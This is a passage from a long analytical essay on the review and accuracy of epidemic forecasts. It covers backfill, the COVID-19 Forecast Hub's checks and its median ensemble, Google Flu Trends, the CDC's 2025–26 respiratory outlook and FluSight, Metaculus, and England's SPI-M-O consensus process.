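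Nobody knows how many events the system misses. On a day with five million values, even 49 recorded events amount to about one value in 100,000. The researchers think that events nobody was shown are far more common than events that a reviewer misjudged. They acknowledge that reviewers may anchor on the ranking and stop after several dull rows, a form of complacency, but believe that having to analyse and record each event reduces the effect. Checking how high the system ranked outbreaks and data errors on the day, once they had come to light, would be more informative than reviewing a random sample of the unseen values, nearly all of which would be unremarkable.

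### How backfill hides a rising epidemic

Some errors affect the newest values of a series every week. In the invented epidemic below, hospital admissions grow by about a fifth each week. The health department receives half of each week's reports by the end of that week, 80% a week later, 95% after two weeks and the rest after three.

| Week | Final count | Count shown at the end of week 5 | Count first shown for that week |
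|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 240 | 240 | 120 |
| 3 | 290 | 276 | 145 |
| 4 | 350 | 280 | 175 |
| 5 | 420 | 210 | 210 |

At the end of week 5, admissions have just risen to 420, but an official who opens the chart sees them level off at 280 and then fall by a quarter to 210. A model fitted to the charted figures would forecast a further decline.

A reviewer who has kept the earlier versions of the data can compare each week's first count with the previous week's first count. Each is about a fifth higher than the last (final column), so the epidemic is growing. Dividing the latest count by the usual completeness of 50% gives the correct figure, 420.

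Both methods assume that reports arrive at their usual pace. If a public holiday cuts the share that arrives on time to 40%, the first count for week 5 is 168, which is lower than the 175 first reported for week 4. The corrected estimate is then 336, while the true count is 420, so the reviewer also needs to know about the holiday. Delphi's interface shows how much a value's anomaly score has changed as revisions came in, which helps the reviewer judge how far to trust a score that is only a day old.

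Late reports can also produce a false surge if a health department assigns them to the day they arrived. In the data available on 15 February 2021, Ohio's COVID-19 deaths had a large spike. A week later, those deaths appeared under earlier dates, but teams had already submitted forecasts based on the spike. Nevada's reported cases jumped in March 2022 while actual cases were falling. Nobody caught the problem, so forecasts from several institutions were wrong.

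### The Forecast Hub's checks

The forecasts for Ohio went to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Many of the models came from universities, but companies and unaffiliated individuals could also submit forecasts.

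A program checked each file before the hub accepted it. The file had to arrive within two days of the date on the forecast, so that no team could wait to see the outcome, and it had to use the required date format and probability levels. Predicted counts could not be negative, and a model's upper estimates could not be lower than its lower ones. Cramer and colleagues report that, beyond these checks, the hub did not exclude any forecast from the dataset because of its values or its author's background. This was sensible for an archive that researchers would use to judge forecasters, because removing absurd forecasts would have made the forecasters' record look better than it was.

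A team that found a bug could replace or retract its forecast if it confirmed that the new version used only data available at the time of the original forecast. The hub kept both versions, so anyone can see what the team changed.

Entry into the weekly ensemble was harder. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, explain that a model needed a complete set of probability levels for all four weeks ahead. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, a study of methods for combining the hub's forecasts, lists further rules for total deaths to date. The hub excluded forecasts in which this total fell, except that it allowed a drop of up to 10% in the first week for corrections to the data. It also excluded forecasts of more deaths than a place had inhabitants.

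If a state had reported 10,000 deaths, a forecast of 9,200 for the following week would pass and one of 8,900 would fail. Such rules are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they catch only forecasts that are nearly impossible. A forecast that weekly deaths will rise from 100 to 2,000, for example, would pass them all.

Until the week of 28 July 2020, according to the same study, the hub's staff screened out forecasts like that by eye, comparing forecasts of deaths with the reported numbers and excluding the outliers. This account comes from users of the data, not from the hub, but the date is consistent with Ray and colleagues' report that the hub changed how it combined forecasts that month.

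### From the mean to the median

The change was from the mean to the median. Suppose that five models forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 2,000 deaths, the last because of a bug. The mean is 492, which is far from all five forecasts, and the median is 120. If the bug produced a forecast of 20,000 instead, the mean would rise to 4,092, but the median would still be 120.

Correctly removing the outlier lowers the ensemble from 492 to 115 if it is a mean, but only from 120 to 115 if it is a median. With a median, reviewers therefore gain little by excluding forecasts by hand, and nobody has to decide on a Monday afternoon which of several dozen teams has made a mistake. The hub took the median separately at each probability level, so one extreme upper limit could not stretch the ensemble's interval either.

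Ray and colleagues found that the two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly, as with the Ohio deaths. A single model with an extreme forecast usually caused these failures.

The median has two weaknesses that a human reviewer might have compensated for. It does not correct an error that most of the models share, and a lone correct forecast has little effect on it. In July 2021 only one model in the hub predicted the rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and an equally weighted median gave that model no more influence than any other. More generally, the median ensemble's case forecasts tended to be too low.

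The hub tested the obvious remedy of giving more weight to models with a good recent record. This improved death forecasts, for which a few models were consistently good, and the hub switched those forecasts to the weighted method in November 2021. But it made case forecasts worse in the test that began in May 2021. The model that had predicted the rise of Delta kept forecasting growth as the wave receded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The weighted ensemble raised that model's weight just as its performance dropped. A reviewer who manually favoured the model with the best recent record would have made the same mistake. Much the same happened in January 2022 with another model, which predicted the rise of Omicron but overshot near the peak.

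### Case forecasts at the turning points

The CDC published the hub's case forecasts on its website for less than a year and a half. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them, for the country, its states and its counties, in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They compared each model with a baseline that assumes next week's cases will equal this week's and bases its range on past changes. Only seven of 22 sets of state forecasts beat this baseline.

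The forecasts were worst when cases were changing fast. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' later counts, even for forecasts one week ahead. Coverage fell below half again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. Teams generally forecast too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. They were most likely to predict a clear increase for weeks in which cases were peaking. The typical forecast extended the recent trend and changed direction only after cases had.

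The teams' narrow intervals made this worse. During rises and falls, the baseline predicted no change but still beat most teams because its intervals were wider. Many of the models would have scored better with wider intervals and the same central forecasts.

To test whether bad data, as in Ohio and Nevada, explained the poor case forecasts, Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks whose counts health departments later revised and, separately, those with anomalous counts. The results hardly changed. Better screening would have prevented some embarrassing forecasts, but it would probably not have made the case forecasts reliable at turning points. Forecasters of deaths can look at reported cases, which rise first, but forecasters of cases have no comparably early signal. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, a parallel study of the hub's death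 forecasts, found that the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes and that its average error was 39% lower than the baseline's.

One team's case forecasts did much better than the rest. The team combined three machine-learning models with weights that it chose by hand each week, based on the previous week's performance. Its forecasts were the only ones whose 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at every geographical level. But Lopez and colleagues could not separate the effect of the hand-picked weights from that of the models or their data. The team also stopped submitting in June 2021, so its method was not tested in the Delta wave, when the hub's own performance-based weights performed poorly.

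### Withholding the forecasts

In September 2021 the hub cut its main ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks ahead to one, and on 22 December 2021 the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. The last set it posted had the worst scores of the period, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every forecast horizon.

This was an unusual kind of override. The CDC had no better forecast of the Omicron wave to replace the ensemble's. It judged the forecasts by their record over several waves and withdrew them all, including the good ones. Coverage had first fallen sharply thirteen months earlier.

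Lopez and colleagues do not estimate how much harm the withdrawal did. But the ensemble scored better than the baseline in every phase of the epidemic, so a planner who replaced the missing forecast with the assumption that next week would resemble this week had, on average, a less accurate forecast.

But a better score does not prove that a forecast was worth publishing. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases this week. The baseline's 95% interval for next week runs from 600 to 1,400 and the ensemble's from 900 to 1,600. Then 2,500 cases arrive. The interval score is 800 + 40 × 1,100 = 44,800 for the baseline and 700 + 40 × 900 = 36,700 for the ensemble, so the ensemble has the better (lower) score. But a hospital that had trusted either forecast would have been unprepared, and the ensemble carried the authority of the national health agency. Without any forecast, the hospital's planners might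 have looked at how quickly Omicron was spreading elsewhere and done better than both.

The loss was also limited because the hub continued to produce case forecasts and kept its website open to the public. The withdrawal mainly removed the CDC's endorsement. A state with its own modellers could still download the forecasts and discount them as it saw fit, but a small county that relied on the CDC's page probably went without. Because the hub archived the forecasts made after December 2021, researchers can calculate the accuracy of those the CDC did not publish, though not how officials would have used them.

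The CDC could have taken milder steps, such as publishing wider intervals or showing recent coverage next to each forecast. It was also working with the hub on an ensemble that included only the forecast horizons that met rules based on recent performance. Such rules spare officials an argument about each forecast, but they depend on outcomes that are already known. Coverage was highest in the quiet periods between waves, so the rules could readmit case forecasts after a few calm weeks, just before the next wave made them unreliable again.

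### Forecast hubs since the pandemic

All of these hub results date from 2020 to early 2022, and forecasting methods have since developed. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) addresses the tendency to overshoot at peaks. Its method multiplies a forecast by a factor that shrinks as predicted infections accumulate, to reflect the falling number of people left to infect. Applied retrospectively to the hub's four-week ensemble from June 2021 to May 2023, the method improved forecasts by 5.2% overall and by 10% before and during peaks. In a simulated epidemic, the correction stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so it would help little with the other failure, missing the start of a wave caused by a new pathogen.

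In the 2023–24 season, the CDC still regularly issued short-term forecasts of influenza hospitalisations for the country, the states and the territories, according to *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*.

Cramer and colleagues list the CDC's 2022 influenza forecasting challenge and several European hubs among the later projects that adapted the COVID-19 hub's infrastructure, which includes automatic checks of each file. Those checks concern a forecast's form, and their use does not show whether anyone at the newer hubs also looks at the numbers before combining the forecasts.

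Reviewers can also exclude models for their past performance, instead of relying on format rules or visual inspection. Australia did this in its national COVID-19 ensemble between 2020 and 2022. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the most common reason for leaving a model out was a large and systematic bias in its forecasts from previous weeks. This criterion is easier to defend than a judgement that a curve looks odd, and using it avoids penalising a forecaster merely for disagreeing with the others. But it can still lead reviewers to exclude a model whose bias is about to disappear because conditions have changed.

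Europe's current hub, RespiCast, has collected forecasts of respiratory illness for 26 countries since 2023. Over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, its ensemble beat a no-change baseline in most countries and weeks, and its prediction intervals were generally reliable but somewhat too narrow. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) attributes the ensemble's weaker weeks to the course of the epidemics, fewer participating teams, noisier data and late reports.

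## New influenza strains in 2009 and 2025–26

A new influenza strain is hard to forecast with a model fitted to past seasons, because it can change who falls ill, how quickly the infection spreads and how people respond. When the 2009 pandemic began, Google was publishing a model's influenza estimates directly on a public website. In the winter of 2025–26, the CDC combined models with expert judgement, and a new strain became dominant after the experts had given their first assessment.

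### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated what share of current doctor visits in the United States were for influenza-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat). The CDC collected the same figure from a network of clinics but took one to two weeks to publish it.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They tested each of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States separately, to see how closely its weekly frequency had followed the CDC's figures in nine regions since 2003. They then combined the best-matching queries and found that the top 45 worked best. A linear equation converted the share of searches that used these queries into a share of doctor visits, with both shares expressed as log-odds. In 2007–08, which they had kept out of the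 fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that the developers matched 50 million search queries to only 1,152 data points. Some queries would fit by chance, or because people searched for them more in winter, when flu is also more common. The developers had removed searches about high-school basketball by hand for this reason, but a model built this way could still partly be detecting winter rather than flu.

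The CDC's laboratory identified the new H1N1 virus in two Californian children in mid-April 2009, and within weeks clinics and New York's emergency departments were seeing a wave of illness out of season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) concluded that Google's model missed this first wave of the pandemic completely. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reported a correlation of 0.29 between the model's estimates and the clinics' figures for the summer phase. The model relied heavily on searches about the complications of influenza, and those searches changed during the pandemic.

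In September 2009 Google refitted the model with data from the first months of the pandemic. The correlation for the summer phase rose to 0.95, but this is weak evidence of how well the new version would have done at the time, because Google had fitted it to data from those same months.

The refitted model later overestimated flu instead, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate rose to more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A model that used only the CDC's earlier reports had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

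A reviewer who compared each month's estimates with the CDC's later reports would have noticed an error that lasted two years. In April 2009 the same comparison would have been reassuring, because the model had done well until then, and the warning of the new strain came from laboratories and clinics.

### The August 2025 outlook

CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026) includes human judgement from the start. Its assessments of COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) use historical data, scenario modelling and expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' probabilities and reasons.

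In August 2025 the CDC expected the combined peak in hospitalisations to be within 20% of the previous winter's peak of 19.5 per 100,000 people in a week, a range of 15.6 to 23.4. SDAHO's *CDC Releases Respiratory Illness Season Outlook* (2025), a notice to South Dakota's hospitals, repeated the agency's statement that it had "low to moderate confidence" in this expectation. But CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season* reported that the experts gave it a probability of roughly 80%. A hospital planner could reasonably have considered an 80% forecast fairly firm but given little weight to one made with "low to moderate confidence".

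Gavi's *Flu season is coming* reported that the CDC predicted, with moderate confidence, an influenza season of moderate severity for 2025–26. The agency classifies a season by doctor visits for influenza-like illness, hospitalisations and deaths. CDC's *2025-2026 United States Flu Season* explains that it compares the highest weekly figure for each with thresholds from past seasons. The 2024–25 season had been a high-severity one, and such seasons seldom occur two years in a row, partly because many people still have some immunity from the year before.

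The COVID-19 outlook relied more on modelling. The CDC ran one scenario in which no variant moderately able to evade immunity emerged, and another in which one did. RT Magazine reported peaks of 3.8 to 5.9 hospitalisations per 100,000 without such a variant and 6.7 to 9.5 with one. The previous winter's peak had been 4.2, and the experts expected the next one to be similar or higher. They expected RSV to be similar to the previous winter.

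The outlook also listed developments that could raise the combined peak: a COVID-19 variant that strongly evaded immunity, an influenza subtype with more severe outcomes, or lower vaccine uptake or effectiveness. Reviewers can use such a list to know in advance which news should change the forecast. There was soon reason to ask whether two of the three were happening.

### Subclade K and the gap in national data

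Influenza A(H3N2) has circulated in people since 1968 and keeps changing enough to escape some of the immunity from earlier infections and vaccines. In 2025 a new branch, subclade K, spread at the end of the southern hemisphere's winter, after the World Health Organization had chosen the strain for the northern hemisphere's vaccine. *With an absent CDC and mismatched 'subclade K' flu strain*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes how Canadian researchers warned that November of the mismatch between the vaccine and subclade K. Subclade K made up about 90% of influenza samples in early data from Britain and Japan.

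The United States was then publishing almost no influenza data because the federal government had shut down on 1 October for lack of a budget. *A National Lens on Respiratory Illness Activity* (Gillani and Oyefolu, 2025) lists the systems and products the CDC suspended, including its monitoring of emergency departments, its laboratory network, its weekly influenza report and the seasonal outlook. The agency had last posted its weekly respiratory data on 26 September. Reports resumed seven weeks later, on 14 November, according to *US FluView weekly surveillance flu report 2025-2026 season for trend analysis* (Commonground, 2025), a forum thread that reposts them.

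It came at a fairly quiet time. The CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025) still described national activity as low, though increasing, in the week ending 15 November. Most states kept collecting their own data, and the CDC could later chart hospital admissions from October onwards. In the meantime, reviewers lacked the CDC's detailed analysis of the viruses, which is how they would normally recognise a new strain. The agency had also promised to update the outlook every two months, but the first update did not appear until December.

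Foreign data filled part of the gap, but the evidence on the vaccine was mixed. Laboratories test how well antibodies from ferrets infected with the vaccine strain recognise circulating viruses. By late December, the antibodies had recognised only 3 of 59 American H3N2 viruses well, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* for the last week of the year. Yet in England, where subclade K was already widespread, early estimates showed that the vaccine prevented 70% to 75% of hospital visits for influenza in children and 30% to 40% in adults. Those figures are normal for the time of year, although they came from people vaccinated only recently.

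The difference mattered for hospitals because modellers had estimated that vaccination at the previous year's rate would prevent 39% of influenza hospitalisations (range 28% to 50%). If the vaccine had given no protection, hospitals would have had about 64% more influenza patients than the modellers expected (1 / 0.61 = 1.64). A reviewer could not have used a model fitted to past seasons to judge whether the evidence from ferrets or from English hospitals was the better guide.

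The word "severe" also needed interpreting, since it could refer to how sick patients were or to how many were admitted. At an online meeting for health departments on 19 December, recorded in the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation's *CORI Community of Practice November Special Session* (2025), the physician Dan Jernigan argued that H3N2 does not make individual patients sicker. Among people already in hospital, the H1N1 strain descended from the 2009 pandemic has led to more intensive care and more deaths. H3N2 fills more beds because it infects more people, especially older ones, and it caused 58% of influenza hospitalisations between 2010 and 2019. A hospital could therefore have run out of beds even if a clinician correctly reported that the new patients looked no worse than usual.

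### The December update

At the same meeting, Rebecca Kahn of the CDC presented the updated outlook. The experts still thought the influenza season would most likely be moderate, but they lowered their confidence from moderate to low. They explained that nobody knew how well the vaccine would work in the United States or how susceptible Americans were to subclade K, which could make the season more severe.

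They removed the words "or higher" from the COVID-19 forecast because no variant with a moderate ability to evade immunity had appeared, and expected, with moderate confidence, a peak similar to the previous winter's. They left the RSV and combined forecasts unchanged.

The update lowered confidence in the forecast, and this was a better caveat than most because it named the strain and explained what was uncertain about it. But it gave planners no probabilities. An official who had prepared in August for a moderate season could not tell whether the chance of a severe one had risen from 15% to 20% or from 15% to 40% (invented figures), and a rise to 40% might justify opening another ward.

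### The forecast of 10 December

The CDC also publishes short-term forecasts through FluSight, an annual challenge in which outside teams submit influenza forecasts for the agency to combine. For the forecast dated 10 December, 30 groups, including the California health department and the Delphi Group, supplied 38 models. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) predicted that hospitals would probably report between 5,400 and 26,800 influenza admissions for the week ending 27 December, but they initially reported 33,301.

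The CDC warned in general terms that ensembles may miss rapid changes, but did not mention subclade K. It also warned that in 29 states, and in the country as a whole, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. If the missing data made the latest count too low, most of the models probably started from a number that was too low, and combining them would not have corrected the error.

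The text gives no probability level for the range. The agency's later assessment, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), shows the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals and reports that both failed to anticipate the late-December rise. Since the upper end of the published range is five times the lower end, it is presumably the 95% interval. On that reading, the interval score for the first-reported count is:

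(26,800 − 5,400) + 40 × (33,301 − 26,800) = 21,400 + 260,040 = 281,440

The interval would contribute 7,036 to the sum in the weighted interval score, and its width accounts for less than a tenth of that. The remaining 6,501 is the number of patients above the interval's upper end. That number counts the same whatever the interval's level, so the uncertainty about the level hardly changes the assessment.

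The forecast's measured error grew as later reports arrived. CIDRAP's *US respiratory virus activity reaches high levels as flu, RSV spread* (2026) gave the following week's first count as 39,945, so admissions still seemed to be rising in early January. Once late reports were included, the peak was the week ending 27 December, with more than 40,000 admissions. The interval score against a count of 40,000 is 549,400, nearly twice the original figure.

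A separate CDC network, which covers about a tenth of the population, made an even larger revision. It first put the influenza hospitalisation rate for that week at 8.4 per 100,000, but the final evaluation gives 13.3. The first figure left out more than a third of the patients and so made the season look less severe than it was.

Reviewers would have had little time to correct the forecast. The data ended on 6 December, when 8.1% of respiratory samples were testing positive for influenza. A week later the figure was 14.8%, as CIDRAP's *US flu activity takes big jump as 2 deaths in kids confirmed* (2025) reported, and by the week ending 27 December it was 32.9%. On 10 December the best evidence for a steep rise came from Britain, where cases had already risen early and sharply. A reviewer could have used it to warn that the upper half of the range was more likely than usual. Widening the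 range to include 40,000 would have been less helpful, since few hospitals can plan for a range of 5,400 to 40,000.

The ensemble ranked seventh overall of the 39 models evaluated and was one of 12 that consistently beat a no-change baseline in every jurisdiction. But it failed at the turning points, as the COVID-19 ensemble had, and its prediction intervals also missed the rapid fall in mid-January.

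This time the CDC kept publishing its forecasts, whereas it had withdrawn its COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021. By February it had added a warning to the forecast page, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), that accuracy had declined during rapid changes that season. The warning probably came too late to help many hospitals with the influenza A wave, which had peaked more than six weeks earlier.

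### The odds of a severe season

The forecasting website Metaculus published monthly estimates of the probability that the CDC would class the season as high or very high severity. The CDC's December update included no such estimates. Metaculus drew its estimates from a crowd of forecasters, including five professionals whom the site counts among its most accurate.

| Update | Probability of high or very high severity | What the forecasters said |
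|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 25% | 61% for a moderate season |
| 24 November 2025 | 31.6% | the number of mutations in H3N2 added uncertainty |
| 15 December 2025 | 28.2% | a slight decrease |
| 8 January 2026 | 44% | cases were following the path of earlier high-severity seasons |
| 27 February 2026 | 17% | cases had fallen rapidly |
| March 2026 | 8.5% at most | 91.5% that the season would stay moderate |

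The forecasters in Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025) started from much the same view as the CDC. A month later, after early results from the United States and Canada, they had raised the share of influenza A they expected to be H3N2 from below half to 82.7%. Their view of severity barely changed. According to Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update November 2025* (2025), they considered past frequencies and immunity from the previous winter more informative than the mutations.

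The human forecasters were therefore also relying on past seasons. Unlike a fitted model, they could explain why the past should still apply, but their reasoning would have failed in the same way if subclade K had escaped most existing immunity. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025) shows that they were slightly less worried in mid-December, just as the CDC's experts were lowering their confidence and the steepest part of the rise was beginning.

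The forecasters gave a severe season its highest probability on 8 January, after the peak. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026) also gives their median forecast of the peak influenza rate as 10.7 per 100,000, up from 9.7 in November. The rate had already reached 13.3 in the last week of December, but it was first reported as 8.4, so 10.7 looked like a forecast of further growth. Because some reports arrived late, the forecasters underestimated the current rate, and they extended the recent trend much as the models did.

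The CDC classed the season as moderate, so the outcome that the forecasters had always thought more likely occurred. One season cannot show whether 28% or 44% was the better probability. The forecasters' record on the details was mixed. In late February, Metaculus reported that they thought a second influenza wave very unlikely. A later CDC presentation, summarised in the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit's *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026), described two waves, with influenza B peaking in March. The second wave did not change the severity class, and the forecasters had taken the rise in influenza B into account by Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update March 2026* (2026).

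The site also reviewed its own crowd's forecasts of the size of the COVID-19 peak. Its February update used only those from professionals, because the wider community's forecasts were erroneous.

### A correct total from mismatched parts

The CDC's spring 2026 evaluation, *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, gives a combined peak of 16.6 hospitalisations per 100,000, in the week ending 3 January. This was 15% below the previous winter's peak of 19.5, and within the 20% band. The outlook was less accurate for the individual diseases.

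| Weekly peak per 100,000 | August expectation | December expectation | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | within 20% of last season | unchanged | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| COVID-19 | similar or higher | similar, moderate confidence | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Influenza | moderate severity, moderate confidence | moderate severity, low confidence | high severity | 13.3, moderate severity |
| RSV | similar | similar, moderate confidence | 3.9 | 3.0 |

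COVID-19 peaked at less than half the previous winter's rate. The season was an unusually fair test of a scenario projection, because the lower scenario assumed that no variant good at evading immunity would become common, and none did. The model still projected too high a peak, although its median peak date of 10 January was only about a week late.

The CDC offers several explanations. A large summer wave, which peaked in early September at 2.6 per 100,000, may have left many people immune. The circulating variants may have caused milder disease, people's varied histories of infection and vaccination may have protected them better, or hospitals may have tested and reported less. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the CDC fitted the model to hospitalisations inferred from emergency department visits, and these later diverged from the numbers hospitals reported. The CDC says that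 refitting the model to the hospital reports did not substantially change the projections, but it has not published that analysis.

The experts could have corrected the model on at least one of these points. The summer wave peaked after the August outlook, but by December they knew about it and had named summer activity as something to consider. They responded by dropping "or higher", which moved the forecast in the right direction but not nearly far enough. In mid-December, Metaculus forecasters were a little closer with a predicted peak of 3.5, but they also underestimated the fall.

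The CDC describes the RSV peak of 3.0 as approximately 20% below last season's 3.9 and therefore consistent with its outlook. On these figures the fall is 23%, which is outside the outlook's 20% limit. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even a fall from 3.85 to 3.05 is almost 21%. In March the agency had put the rate for the same week at 3.2, which would have been 18% lower and within the limit, but late data reduced it. The difference would not matter to a hospital, but an agency that grades its own forecasts should apply the limit it set.

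The combined forecast was still correct despite these errors because its band was wide and COVID-19 was a small part of the total. In the peak week, influenza and RSV together accounted for 14.6 of the 16.6. COVID-19 could have been anywhere from 1.0 to 8.8 that week without taking the total outside the band. A correct forecast of the total is therefore almost no evidence of whether the experts understood COVID-19.

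The outlook was right because a large influenza wave made up for the weak COVID-19 one. If influenza had reached only the 9.7 that Metaculus forecasters expected in November, the combined rate that week would have been at most 14.7, even if RSV had peaked at the same time, and the outlook would have been wrong. The CDC's experts forecast influenza as a severity class, not a rate, so the outlook doesn't show whether they expected a wave that large or made two errors that offset each other. The timing helped them less, because RSV peaked in late February, seven weeks after the combined rate did. If all three diseases had peaked together, the total would have been 18.3.

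It is also hard to show that the experts improved on a simple rule. The CDC based the combined forecast partly on a peak that had been fairly stable for three years. Anyone who predicted last year's figure, give or take 20%, would have got the same answer. Similarly, a forecaster who knew only that severe influenza seasons rarely occur two years in a row would have chosen "moderate".

The experts' best decision may have been to leave the influenza forecast unchanged. The vaccine was mismatched and the news from abroad was alarming, so they could easily have raised the forecast to "high", which would have been wrong. They kept it and said that they trusted it less, which fitted the evidence at the time. But Australian experts had also expected an ordinary season in July 2017, and they were mistaken. The CDC's experts were least confident about influenza, which they classed correctly, and more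 confident about COVID-19, which they misjudged by half, so their confidence labels were no guide to accuracy in this one season.

### The 2026–27 outlook

The CDC again expects hospitalisations to peak at a level similar to last season's in 2026–27, according to *What vaccines doctors say you may need for respiratory virus season*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH. If "similar" means within 20%, as it did the year before, the combined peak should fall between 13.3 and 19.9 per 100,000.

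Influenza activity began rising early, in late August, and this time H1N1 dominates. RTTNews' *CDC Warns Of Rising Flu Activity Across US As Hospitalizations Increase* (2026) reports that 455 of the 460 influenza A samples subtyped in one week that autumn were H1N1. The FluSight forecast for the week ending 28 November was 8,300 to 34,400 admissions, with the upper end again several times the lower. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) found that activity was still increasing in the week ending 21 November.

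A growing share of the H1N1 viruses carry a mutation called G155E, in a part of the virus that antibodies recognise. IBTimes UK's *Early US Flu Season Surges as Mutated H1N1 Raises Vaccine Concerns* (2026) reports that ferret antibodies recognised 82 of 88 H1N1 viruses well, but studies of human blood found weaker responses to some viruses with the mutation. The CDC considers it too early to say how the mutation will affect the vaccine, and sees insufficient evidence that it caused the season's early start or makes the illness worse. Reviewers have some reason not to rely on the ferret tests alone, because the previous autumn's ferret tests on subclade K had suggested a much less effective vaccine than the first English hospital data showed.

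## England's consensus forecasts: October 2020 and Omicron

England's COVID-19 models went through a weekly review. The modelling group, SPI-M-O (the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational), had about 50 members from universities and Public Health England. It reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), where virologists, clinicians and behavioural scientists also took part. SAGE's chairs, Patrick Vallance (the Government Chief Scientific Adviser) and Chris Whitty (the Chief Medical Officer for England), then advised ministers.

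### From several models to one statement

Angela McLean co-chaired SPI-M-O with Graham Medley from March 2020. McLean (2023) described the timetable in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Research groups sent their papers by Tuesday evening, she read them overnight, and the members argued about them on Wednesday. A secretariat of civil servants drafted a consensus statement. Both co-chairs signed it off so that Vallance and Whitty had it by six on Thursday morning, and SAGE discussed it that day. The formal advice was SAGE's minutes, which Vallance and Whitty usually finished within a day.

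McLean estimated that seeking a consensus took a day and a half at most. An epidemic that doubles every week grows by about 16% in that time, which seems acceptable in exchange for having other experts review the work.

*Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least two groups analysed each policy question independently. SPI-M-O combined the groups' numbers statistically only for the reproduction number and medium-term projections. For other questions, members compared results and agreed on wording. A statement about relaxing social distancing in May 2020, for example, put graphs from four universities on one page and explained where they differed.

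The medium-term projections covered hospital admissions and deaths up to six weeks ahead. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) lists six models. One extrapolated from hospital cases alone, and another used Google's data on people's movements. Some divided the population by age, while one did not. SPI-M-O reviewed the statistically combined projections, and SAGE agreed them.

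SPI-M-O insisted that these were not forecasts, because they assumed that current trends would continue. In *A consensus of evidence*, a personal account of the group's work, Medley (2022) describes the first two weeks as close to a forecast, because they depend mostly on people who are already infected. He describes the later weeks as a scenario projection in which nothing changes.

Not every statement went through all the stages. Vallance and Whitty considered SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2022) on 20 January 2022. SAGE participants had access to it at their meeting on 28 January but did not formally discuss it.

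### What the groups could find in each other's work

The members' motto was "tell me why I'm wrong". When several teams answer the same question, a coding error or an odd assumption in one model tends to make its results differ from the others, and the team has to explain why. In the first weeks, SPI-M-O had relied on Imperial College, which produced the earliest models. McLean thought the advice improved greatly once several groups worked on the same questions with "largely the same data".

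When models use the same data, disagreements between them are easier to trace, because the cause must lie in the models. But agreement is less informative, because late reporting can make every model start too low, as it may have done in the CDC's influenza forecast of 10 December 2025. Someone therefore has to know how hospitals report, and Medley says the group put a lot of effort into the biases and delays in its data. Shared assumptions also make agreement weaker evidence, and if officials frame a question badly, carefully checking several models' answers will not correct it.

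McLean and Medley, who had both led the group and so were not neutral, addressed the charge of groupthink. McLean denied it, pointing to the many early-career researchers who criticised their seniors' work. Medley wrote that the group had to guard against a collective view, but that it was just as important to stop competition between teams from disrupting the consensus. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, who were also contributors, note that many members had worked together for years and shared a theoretical background. This made quick review possible, but it probably also made members less likely to challenge some assumptions.

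The members reviewed methods and results more than software. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues acknowledge that the group put less emphasis on reproducibility, although some teams checked and published their own code. Outsiders could not always repeat the work exactly. For example, *Modelling the medium-term dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in England*, a later study of the Omicron period, used SPI-M datasets that were not public, though they closely matched the government's online figures.

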